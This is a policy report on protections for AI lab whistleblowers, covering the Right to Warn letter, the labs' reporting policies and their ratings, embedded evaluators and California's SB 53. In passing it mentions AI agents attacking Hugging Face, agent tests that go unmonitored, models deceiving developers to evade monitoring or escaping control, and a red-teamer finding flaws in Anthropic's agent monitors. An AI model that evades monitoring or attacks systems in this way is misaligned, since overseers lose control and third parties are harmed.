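What an employee says probably matters most. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had scarce skills, and OpenAI agreed with their recommendations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI still dismissed them, citing how they had handled information. If that was the real reason, their standing did not protect them in a dispute about confidential material. Even if it was a pretext, OpenAI chose the one ground on which a well-known researcher is easy to dismiss.

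A lab's public warnings about AI protect employees who repeat them, because dismissing someone for doing so would look absurd. A lab that recruits people by saying AI could end civilisation can hardly punish them for saying so on X. Labs preparing for a stock-market listing also have to describe serious risks to investors, which makes it even harder to treat an employee's general warning as disloyal.

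A company with a different image may allow less. Benjamin De Kraker, who worked at Musk's xAI, wrote in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post or lose his job. The post ranked several models by coding ability and placed xAI's unreleased Grok 3 behind some of OpenAI's. By his account, xAI considered even the existence of Grok 3 confidential, although Musk had already talked about it. He resigned and left the post up. A year later, two of xAI's founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left with friendly farewells, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out, according to Tech Brew (2026). Neither episode involved a safety warning, and employees of xAI and Meta signed the July petition, so these cases are weak evidence of a contrast at best.

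Under these norms, researchers can post general opinions more safely than facts from internal logs, so readers of X learn much more about how worried researchers are than about the gaps in monitoring that an auditor or legislator could address.

### People with less room to speak

Most people who work on AI do not have Hubinger's advantages. Contractors who rate a model's answers usually work for another firm, hold no equity in the lab, and can lose the work without the lab formally dismissing them. In September 2025 WIRED reported that GlobalLogic, which supplied such raters to Google, had laid off more than 200 of them during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some believed the firm was retaliating. Google replied that the raters were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors.

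Foreign staff in the United States may depend on their employer for the right to stay. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. A famous researcher can get an offer in a week, but a junior engineer whose former manager hints that she leaked information may not get one in two months. Junior staff of any nationality also have fewer published results to show the next employer.

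Workers elsewhere in the technology industry have lost bargaining power. Layoffs since late 2022, and employers' hopes of automating programmers' work, have left them feeling much less secure, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tech workers are fighting against Silicon Valley's AI push*. Dan Freedman, a union member who has been a Google engineer for 14 years, said in the article that the company used to be open to employees' questions and suggestions but now mainly presses them to do more work with AI.

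### Should worried employees leave?

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make today's AI possible, asked others to follow. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work at the labs is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also warns readers about motivated reasoning, which he has experienced himself. For years he believed that any catastrophe was remote and that someone else would prevent it, because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

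Bengio also has an interest in people leaving, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he told readers that it needed people like them. But his argument does not depend on where they go, and the offer makes leaving more practical for people who still want to do research.

The opposing argument is Hirschman's point about the railways. Suppose six of the ten people who must approve a risky test would object to it. If two of them resign in protest and the lab replaces them with people who don't mind, the test goes ahead. Someone in a thread called *Debate* recommends joining a flawed institution, limiting the damage, and quitting dramatically when something unusually bad happens. The writer also warns that most well-meaning people overestimate how well they would resist the institution's influence.

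*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers whether someone should stay at a lab to raise the alarm in an emergency. The post is sympathetic to the idea but gives three reasons for doubt: labs are likely to restrict the most important information to senior researchers, especially as the stakes rise; an insider gets only one chance to raise the alarm; and the evidence has to be clear. An engineer might not see the decisive log, and if she resigned over a false alarm, nobody would be watching the next set of tests on the public's behalf.

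Critics who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but did not resign. Colleagues came to treat them as official dissenters, whose objections they could predict and discount. Something similar could happen to a safety researcher who objects at every launch meeting.

In a comment on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, one Anthropic employee explained why they had stayed. They work on making models more capable, would rather have a worldwide halt than the present course, and regularly say so inside the company. They thought their work was probably good on balance because it gave Anthropic specifically more influence, and they would probably quit if large numbers of people at other labs felt the same way. A thousand people could each reason like this and stay, even if they would all prefer to leave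 together. Bengio's letter could help with that problem only if enough people answered it at the same time.

The underlying disagreement is about whether insiders change decisions, and the record from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's executives ignored two employees who warned them about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack, but the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns. The answer also depends on the person. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and had little influence to lose, and his departure reached a very large audience. A safety lead who can stop a test gives up much more influence by leaving, and doesn't inform the public if they leave quietly.

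A critic can also leave without giving up the work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton wants outside checks because a lab could now lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Hirschman had noticed that people can't escape a public evil by leaving, since a former official still lives under the bad policy, and that they may do better to fight it from outside. For Benton, that depends on access. Altman promised in September to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, but the labs still decide what evaluators see.

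Employees who plan to stay for now may have less time to use their leverage than they think. Staff told CNN that their leverage will shrink as AI gets better at improving itself, and a researcher who had recently left one of the labs said that models would be able to replace many of them. In the earlier calculation, 100 engineers with a 20% chance of quitting could make their lab fix its monitoring because replacing each one cost $1 million. If a model could do most of their work and the cost of replacing each engineer fell to $200,000, the lab's expected cost from the same threat would be $4 million, and the lab would ignore it.

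## What is a right to warn, and have the labs granted one?

A right to warn is the proposed freedom of AI lab employees to report risks, publicly as a last resort, without punishment. A researcher whom a lab is desperate to keep can often criticise it without formal protection, but the right would cover everyone else. The term comes from the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, whose signatories asked the labs to grant this freedom voluntarily.

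Of the 13 signatories, eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the other six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name while employed at a lab. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as writing that he had nothing to warn about at the time but wanted to make clear that the letter was not just about OpenAI. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

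### Four promises and a condition

The letter asks each company to make four promises:

1. No gagging over risk. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids disparaging or criticising it over risk-related concerns. Nor will it retaliate for such criticism by obstructing any vested economic benefit.
2. An anonymous channel. The company will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise.
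3. Open criticism. The company will support a culture of open criticism. Current and former employees may raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or a suitable independent organisation, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property stay appropriately protected.
4. Disclosure as a last resort. The company will not retaliate against current or former employees for publicly sharing confidential information about risks, if other processes have failed.

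Under the promise about last-resort disclosure, employees may go straight to the public only while their company lacks an adequate anonymous channel to its board, regulators and an independent organisation. Once such a channel exists, they should use it first, because the signatories accept that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily.

Suppose the engineer's lab has a hotline that reaches only its own lawyers. Under the letter, she could immediately tell a reporter that nobody watches two thirds of the tests, though she should leave out the machines' names. If the lab built a channel to all three recipients, she would have to try that first. Two signatories, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, explained that the aim was to get such a channel built and used. But the letter does not define "adequate" or "failed" and sets no deadline, so a lab could keep her waiting by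 never finishing its review.

### Does the argument hold?

The signatories argue that lab employees know things about risk that outsiders do not, and that the companies have financial reasons to keep those things private. Existing law mainly protects employees who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers come from legal conduct. The signatories conclude that employees need further protection and that the companies should promise it.

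The claim about knowledge is largely right. Two OpenAI employees had warned about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, when no outsider could have. But employees miss things too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one person from METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. So outsiders can also give warnings if a lab lets them in.

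There is also good evidence that companies hold back bad news. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), a commentary, says that OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Koch leads AIWI and so campaigns on the subject, but Sam Altman also said of the delays in disclosing such incidents, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

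The labs differ in how much they commit to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. On promises to share the results of safety evaluations, Anthropic scored 77% and Google DeepMind 43%. None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. California now makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The letter describes the labs' duties to inform governments as weak, which is therefore somewhat out of date.

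The claim about the law was accurate in 2024 but is now slightly too strong, because a few statutes have begun to protect some warnings of catastrophic danger. Ordinary safety rules can also narrow the gap in protection. If legislators required labs to monitor every test of an agent, the engineer's concern would become a report of lawbreaking, even if whistleblower law stayed the same.

The weakest step in the letter's argument is the last one, from a need for protection to a promise by the company. thezvi doubted that any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and a lab that wants to punish a critic can usually find another reason to give. Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, defended the letter by pointing out that the labs already reassure the public mainly through voluntary commitments, and that outsiders have no good way to check whether they keep them. He thought OpenAI's Preparedness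 Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, was thorough, but feared that commercial pressure would leave teams too little time to carry it out. An employee who noticed this could tell only the company. Hilton gives a convincing reason to want the promise, but his argument does not make it enforceable.

### What could go wrong

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, published the most detailed criticism of the letter within days. He agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form, but wrote that releasing a lab's confidential information could be "outright dangerous" and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to do so on their own judgement. He would have accepted a narrower request to let staff discuss risk without disclosing confidential material.

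His objection applies almost entirely to last-resort disclosure. A ban on gagging releases no secrets, and the promise of open criticism makes an exception for them. An anonymous channel to an independent organisation adds some risk, because information could leak from that organisation. Achiam had found a real weakness, though "carte blanche" exaggerates it, since the letter allows last-resort disclosure only after other processes have failed. At that point, its main limit on what an employee may reveal is that it should not be unnecessary. Someone could publish a working method for getting bioweapon instructions out of a model and argue that nothing less would prove the flaw. A better version would exclude such details outright, while still letting the engineer report that two thirds of the tests go unwatched.

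thezvi proposed a compromise that depends on the punishment. He found it highly reasonable to ask labs not to sue or blacklist people for raising the alarm, but thought that letting them keep their jobs after revealing secrets would do more harm than good. In a true emergency, an employee should break the rules and accept the consequences. That would deter careless leaks. It would also leave the public dependent on people as willing as Kokotajlo to lose a fortune.

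Employees can also be wrong. Suppose staff raise 100 serious concerns in a year and ten are correct. If all 100 went straight to the press, 90 would be false alarms. If an independent organisation checked them first, it might uphold nine of the ten correct concerns and nine of the 90 mistaken ones. Half of the concerns it upheld would then be correct, compared with one in ten without the check, but it would have dismissed one real danger.

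The letter leaves open whether a process has "failed" when the organisation rejects a concern. If so, the 81 people whose mistaken concerns were rejected may go public anyway, and the check has achieved little. If not, the person who was right about the remaining danger has to keep quiet. One solution would be to treat a process as failed only when nobody competent examined the concern, or when the company ignored a concern the organisation had upheld.

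Self-interested warnings are a smaller problem. An employee who expects to lose her job, or has an offer from a rival, may gain from accusing her lab of recklessness. Companies usually protect only reports made in good faith, which at OpenAI means that the person reasonably believes them. This excludes people who lie, but not people who have convinced themselves of something because it suits them. Still, the gap in the engineer's logs would be there whatever her motives were.

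Achiam also worried that a right to warn would damage trust. Under an informal bargain, he said, lab employees could talk publicly about AI catastrophe, with their leaders' support, as long as they never shared confidential information. If safety staff reserved a right to break that bargain, he expected product teams to stop inviting them to meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions for her view on ethical concerns, knowing she might delay the launch but trusting her to be reasonable.

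Her experience only partly answers the objection, because she raised concerns internally and Achiam feared what people would say outside the company. His worry extends to open criticism, since a product manager may resent a colleague who attacks a launch afterwards, even without revealing any secrets. If leaders do confide less in safety staff, those staff will know of fewer dangers to report.

Events in 2026 fit Achiam's description of the bargain fairly well. Hubinger could warn publicly of human extinction while working at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, citing how they had handled information. But the bargain protects employees only if they know its terms, and the three say the rules were still being developed.

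### What the labs' policies provide

No lab is known to have adopted all four promises. The table compares what five labs offer instead, based on their published policies and on answers they gave for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and the same nonprofit's questionnaire on *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google DeepMind reported no changes between the two. The answers for xAI are from 2025.

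| Lab | Who receives a report | Anonymous? | Retaliation banned? | Full policy public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance team; also managers, HR, Legal and security for misconduct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of its safety policy | Yes | Yes | Only the policy on such breaches |
| Google DeepMind | Board, ethics officer, compliance, Legal, HR or an outside party | Yes | Yes | No, only Google's code of conduct |
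| Meta | Under planned AI rules, a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Manager, Legal or HR | Yes, without stated technical safeguards | In general terms | No |

OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, before the letter, and that October became the first leading AI company to publish its policy on raising concerns. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff could go to a manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is much longer, puts a Compliance team in charge and treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. Its examples of these concerns include weaknesses in monitoring, so the engineer's concern would clearly qualify.

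OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more formally than safety concerns. When someone reports misconduct, an investigator collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. When someone raises a safety concern, Compliance and subject experts review whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee.

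Compliance could close the case with two thirds of the tests still unwatched if the engineer's manager had seen the figures and had the authority to accept the risk. The two employees who warned OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack had already reached top executives, so this kind of review might not have changed the outcome.

OpenAI lets staff report to regulators, law enforcement and Congress without telling the company first. This permission does not cover outside researchers, and the policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the media, as misconduct. When it published the new policy, OpenAI (2026) cited national security and wrote that current and former employees still could not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy also lists using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. This slightly supports OpenAI's position on the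 October dismissals, because a written rule existed nine months before the dispute over Signal.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published safety framework. An outside firm, NAVEX, runs the reporting site. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they are about that officer. Since a revision in February 2026, staff can also ask informally whether something would be a breach.

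At Anthropic, the engineer could use this policy only if the company had promised to monitor such tests. Otherwise she would have to rely on a broader internal policy. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its rules also cover credible safety concerns when no policy has been broken, but outsiders cannot read those rules.

Google DeepMind described the strongest rights of the five. It said it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may go to senior leaders or to regulators. It also said it forbids blacklisting whistleblowers or taking legal action against them. Outsiders cannot verify any of this without the internal policies.

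Meta is writing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers. Reports will reach the Chief AI Officer, who may well have approved the decision being reported. The company is also enforcing a nondisparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling exposes her to a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her book was not a warning about an AI model, so the letter's ban on silencing criticism about risk might not cover it, but Meta's safety researchers can still see how the company treats a critic.

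xAI's policy covered only violations of law, so it would not help the engineer at all. Outside the company, it protected only reports to a regulator.

### How much of the letter the labs have granted

The labs have come closest to granting the part of a right to warn that would stop them from gagging employees. Anthropic has promised not to use nondisparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and Stelling and colleagues found no other company that had made this promise. OpenAI says it has no nondisparagement terms except in mutual agreements. Google DeepMind said that some of its agreements limit public disclosure but leave staff free to report internally or to regulators.

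The labs have built about half of the anonymous channel the signatories wanted. Their hotlines lead to the company's own officers, and employees who want to reach a regulator or an independent safety organisation must do so on their own. Employees also cannot verify the labs' claims of anonymity, such as OpenAI's statement that it cannot see the data that would identify a user of its Integrity Line.

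Even if a hotline works perfectly, the details in a report can identify the person who wrote it. If six people know what share of the tests the lab monitors and the engineer's report includes that figure, her manager can put the chance that she wrote it at one in six, before considering who has complained in the past. She could lower that risk by leaving out the figure, but then Compliance might find the report too vague to act on.

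No lab has published a promise to protect employees who disclose confidential information as a last resort. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they broadly protect employees who raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. The survey question gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples of outside recipients, but it didn't mention confidential information. OpenAI added that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. An employee would be unwise to call a reporter relying only on a survey answer. If none of the hotlines is an adequate channel by the letter's standard, then under the letter's principles staff at all five labs should still be free to go straight to the public.

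### What the ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives late 2025 scores for each company's policy on 29 points, such as whether employees can appeal, based on international standards.

| Lab | Late 2025, out of 10 | July 2026, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
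| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The differences among the top three mean very little. In July 2026 OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes exactly that and had earned ten points for it the year before. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6. Google scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it has said it does so. Companies also get zero wherever information is missing, so Meta's score may have risen as much from answering the questionnaire in 2026 as from better protection.

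The low scores that all five share are more informative. None earned a point for measuring how well its system works or for having an outside auditor certify it. By contrast, 54% of about 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page for its campaign to get the labs to publish their policies. A comparison of internal systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands put Google in the bottom three, so a high rank among AI labs may not mean that a company's system is good.

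Stelling and colleagues ranked the companies very differently in December 2025. They scored the commitments in each company's safety framework. For speak-up culture, they gave 90% to Anthropic and to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, but only 25% to OpenAI. OpenAI keeps its rules on raising concerns in a separate document, which probably explains much of the gap. The score is fair criticism of the framework but a poor guide to how OpenAI treats people who speak up, and it predates the longer policy of January 2026.

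AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls that longer policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. The new text met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations at least in part, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no right of appeal, no evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and no clear statement that employees could enforce the ban on retaliation in court. In the United States, at-will employment terms usually let a company dismiss people despite promises in its internal policies.

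All these ratings are based mainly on documents. The Future of Life Institute also suggests checking what happens in practice with an anonymous survey, in which at least 70% of staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the labs is known to have published such a survey.

### Do employees know and trust the channels?

The available evidence suggests that many employees do not understand or trust their company's internal system for reporting concerns. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors at leading AI companies and found that a large share did not know about the system or did not understand it. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. One person in AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation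 like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken the whistleblowing training.

AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, and unhappy employees are more likely to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. These answers therefore cannot show what proportion of lab staff distrust the channels, but they do match the fear and sense of futility that researchers have found in other workplaces. They also reveal a problem that a lab could easily fix by sending everyone the policy each year, so that nobody has to ask for it.

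### Help from outside

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even internally. Its Contact Hub lists lawyers who work for free, and it offers grants towards legal defence costs. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders help choose the experts who answer their question. Psst.org, a nonprofit cofounded by the lawyer Jennifer Gibson, supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. Hilton recommended the Signals Network, which also supports whistleblowers, and the Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for employees considering speaking out. In 2024 the lawyer Lawrence Lessig represented Kokotajlo and ten other OpenAI employees for free.

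The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, goes further and tells insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department, because company lawyers have to act in the company's interest. AIWI cites figures that seem to support this. About 75% of people who won whistleblower rewards from the Securities and Exchange Commission had first reported internally, but people who had done so made up 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. If both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who didn't.

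The true difference is uncertain, because people who win rewards are not typical whistleblowers. Part of the difference is unsurprising, since a company cannot punish someone it has never heard from. The advice also suits fraud better than the engineer's concern, since she may find no agency able to act, while a colleague could close the gap in an afternoon. A lawyer could help her word the internal report and tell her which records she may lawfully keep.

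### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators working inside a lab could relieve employees of some of the burden of warning about risk. Charnock and colleagues describe embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get much the same access as employees to a lab's internal systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Dario Amodei has committed Anthropic to an ongoing arrangement of this kind. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that includes a promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means that nobody can enforce it in court. Two days later, as Koch pointed out, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, a contact for the outside evaluator METR.

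Evaluators also have reasons to keep quiet, because they sign confidentiality terms and the lab decides whether to invite them back. Laws that protect a company's employees may not cover them, because they work for someone else. The labs' policies only partly fill this gap. AIWI thought Anthropic's policy seemed to include evaluation organisations. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it protects research collaborators, but its written policy applies to employees and others "providing services to OpenAI". It is unclear whether that includes a METR researcher who takes no money from OpenAI.

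Charnock and colleagues propose settling the terms before evaluators arrive, including their access, independence and legal protections. A lab that refuses them information should have to give a specific reason. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The lab could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would note whether the cuts affected their conclusions. They would take serious unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if that failed.

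The paper lists monitoring of internal agents among the areas evaluators should cover first. If evaluators asked the engineer what share of the tests the software monitors, she could tell them as part of her job, without needing a hotline or a reporter. They could then publish the figure in their next report without naming any machines. This would provide much of what the letter's signatories wanted from an independent organisation.

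It would work only if she could answer freely. If Korbak's account of his dismissal is right, a lab would have to protect the staff who talk to evaluators as well as the evaluators. That could conflict with protecting its secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs might supervise evaluators' activity, because people on site will come across sensitive information by accident. But a lab that supervises evaluators can also see which employees talk to them.

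## Which disclosures do the AI whistleblower laws and bills protect?

Employees can seldom enforce a lab's promise not to punish them, so those who want to warn about a danger that breaks no law need statutory protection. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has protected some lab staff since January 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act. New York relies on section 740 of its labour law, which applies to every industry. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act was introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 and is not yet law.

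| | SB 53 | EU Directive | New York, section 740 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for the risk of serious AI incidents | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Employees and individual contractors, current or former | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| What they may report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A suspected breach of the AI Act | Lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger | Lawbreaking, weak security, or a mishandled substantial and specific danger |
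| To whom | Managers, the attorney general, federal authorities | An official internal channel, authorities, sometimes the public | Managers, public bodies | Managers, agencies, Congress |
| Remedy | Court orders, legal fees | Compensation and interim court orders | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Can a contract waive it? | Gag clauses banned, arbitration allowed | No | No express rule | No |

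All four require only a reasonable belief, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still have protection.

### Whom SB 53 covers

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Labs seldom publish how much computation they use for training. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed that threshold. The other leading American labs very probably have by now.

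The special protection applies to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include the harmful theft of a model's parameters, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

The engineer with the unwatched tests may or may not qualify. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a broad reading of the definition could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because they help prevent theft of the model. A narrow reading could include only the few safety staff assigned to catastrophic risks. The Act requires courts to interpret it liberally, which helps her, but the lab's lawyers would reply that legislators deliberately replaced a much wider definition shortly before they passed the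 bill. She has a good claim to be covered if her tests measure how well the agent can hack, but probably not if they measure how well it books travel, even though that agent could also get out onto the internet.

Employees outside this group can still report breaches of SB 53 itself, because the older section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects anyone who reports suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and they may not make materially false statements about such risks. If a lab promises in its framework to monitor every test and doesn't, it is breaking the law, and any employee may report it.

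The engineer's lab made no such promise. The law still requires its framework to describe how the lab manages the dangers of internal use, including a model getting around oversight, so leaving the subject out entirely would be a breach. But a vague paragraph would probably satisfy the law, leaving her with no breach to report.

### More than 50 people or $1 billion

To report a danger that breaks no law, a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that it is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, excluding losses in share value. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack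 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The threshold can exclude a risk with a much higher average loss than one that might qualify. Suppose one unwatched agent has an even chance of doing $900 million of damage. The average loss is $450 million, but the risk falls below the threshold. Another agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing $2 billion of damage. The average loss is only $1 million, but the risk might qualify. The Act does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as "material", so the engineer would have to guess, and she would probably want a lawyer's opinion first.

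In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) calls the standard too high and expects companies to exploit each qualification in court. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a model that harms hundreds of people in separate events might never cause a "single incident", and that a human-directed cyberattack falls outside the definition regardless of its size.

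Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a catastrophic danger that is still only foreseeable. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how the bill changed, wrongly lists it as giving no protection before harm occurs. Most of the Act's "critical safety incidents" do require that someone has already been hurt, but that list determines which employees are covered and what the company must report to the state.

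An employee who had predicted the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and nothing worse, would nonetheless not have described a catastrophic risk under this threshold. The attack killed nobody, and nothing public suggests that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the gap a mistake.

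### Where a report goes, and what the employee gets

The Act protects covered employees who report to a manager, to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, to the attorney general, or to a "federal authority". It doesn't define "federal authority", and Luskin thinks the term may not include members of Congress. The Act doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, researchers or foreign regulators, even in an emergency.

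Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except with anyone the report accuses. Sharing reports with directors would have helped the two OpenAI employees whose emails reached only the company's executives, because the directors would have received the warning too.

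But an employee can use the channel properly and still lose her protection, because submitting a report requires only good faith, while suing over retaliation requires reasonable cause. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of an employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause, and whose identity then comes out. The Act does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify her.

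Reports to the state are somewhat safer. Covered employees may use the attorney general's existing hotline, and a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains that officials must keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts these reports from public records requests, though critics complain that it has no confidentiality rule for them. It is less clear what officials would do with the engineer's report, since the attorney general has no obvious power to intervene if the lab has broken no law.

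In retaliation cases, SB 53 applies the same burdens of proof as section 1102.5. A court can award legal fees, but the law does not mention back pay or damages, and Luskin expects lawsuits over what employees can recover. The state's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, or 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

The most valuable remedy is a quick court order requiring the lab to keep an employee on while the case continues. A judge deciding whether to issue one has to consider whether her dismissal would frighten colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. The engineer's remaining $750,000 of equity vests over 18 months. If the order lasted six months and her equity kept vesting, she would earn $250,000 of it, 25 times the maximum fine.

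### How the bill shrank

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited protection to covered employees. The committee's list of changes also includes cutting the maximum penalty for companies from $10 million to $1 million and removing mandatory independent audits.

It is unclear who asked for the narrower whistleblower terms. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall details of the last weeks of the session, and the state Senate withheld records of direct communications with his office. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, an industry group, and that Anthropic had given technical assistance. Anthropic publicly supported the law.

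Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said companies had worried about bad publicity and losing trade secrets, and that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly. Limiting protection to people who work on these risks should also make reports better informed.

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to exclude contractors. SB 53 protects only reports made to managers or government officials, so a contractor who relied on it would not be giving secrets to a competitor. The state could still leak them, but it could also leak secrets from an employee's report.

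A better argument for a narrow law is that employees could make false claims. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from shortly before the final vote, warned that the bill could become a "layoff shield", because an employee who expected to lose her job could file a report, get a court order and stay on the payroll for months. Lawyers could also use the quarterly reports to directors against the company in other lawsuits.

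The first danger is real but smaller than the post suggests. A judge needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab violated the section, so an employee must give some reason to link her dismissal to her report. The Act also lets the lab dismiss her for unrelated conduct while an order is in force. The post sensibly proposed stating the need for that link more clearly and making employees who bring baseless claims pay legal costs. Its complaint about the records is less persuasive, because a large part of the reason to warn directors is that they cannot claim ignorance after reading the warning.

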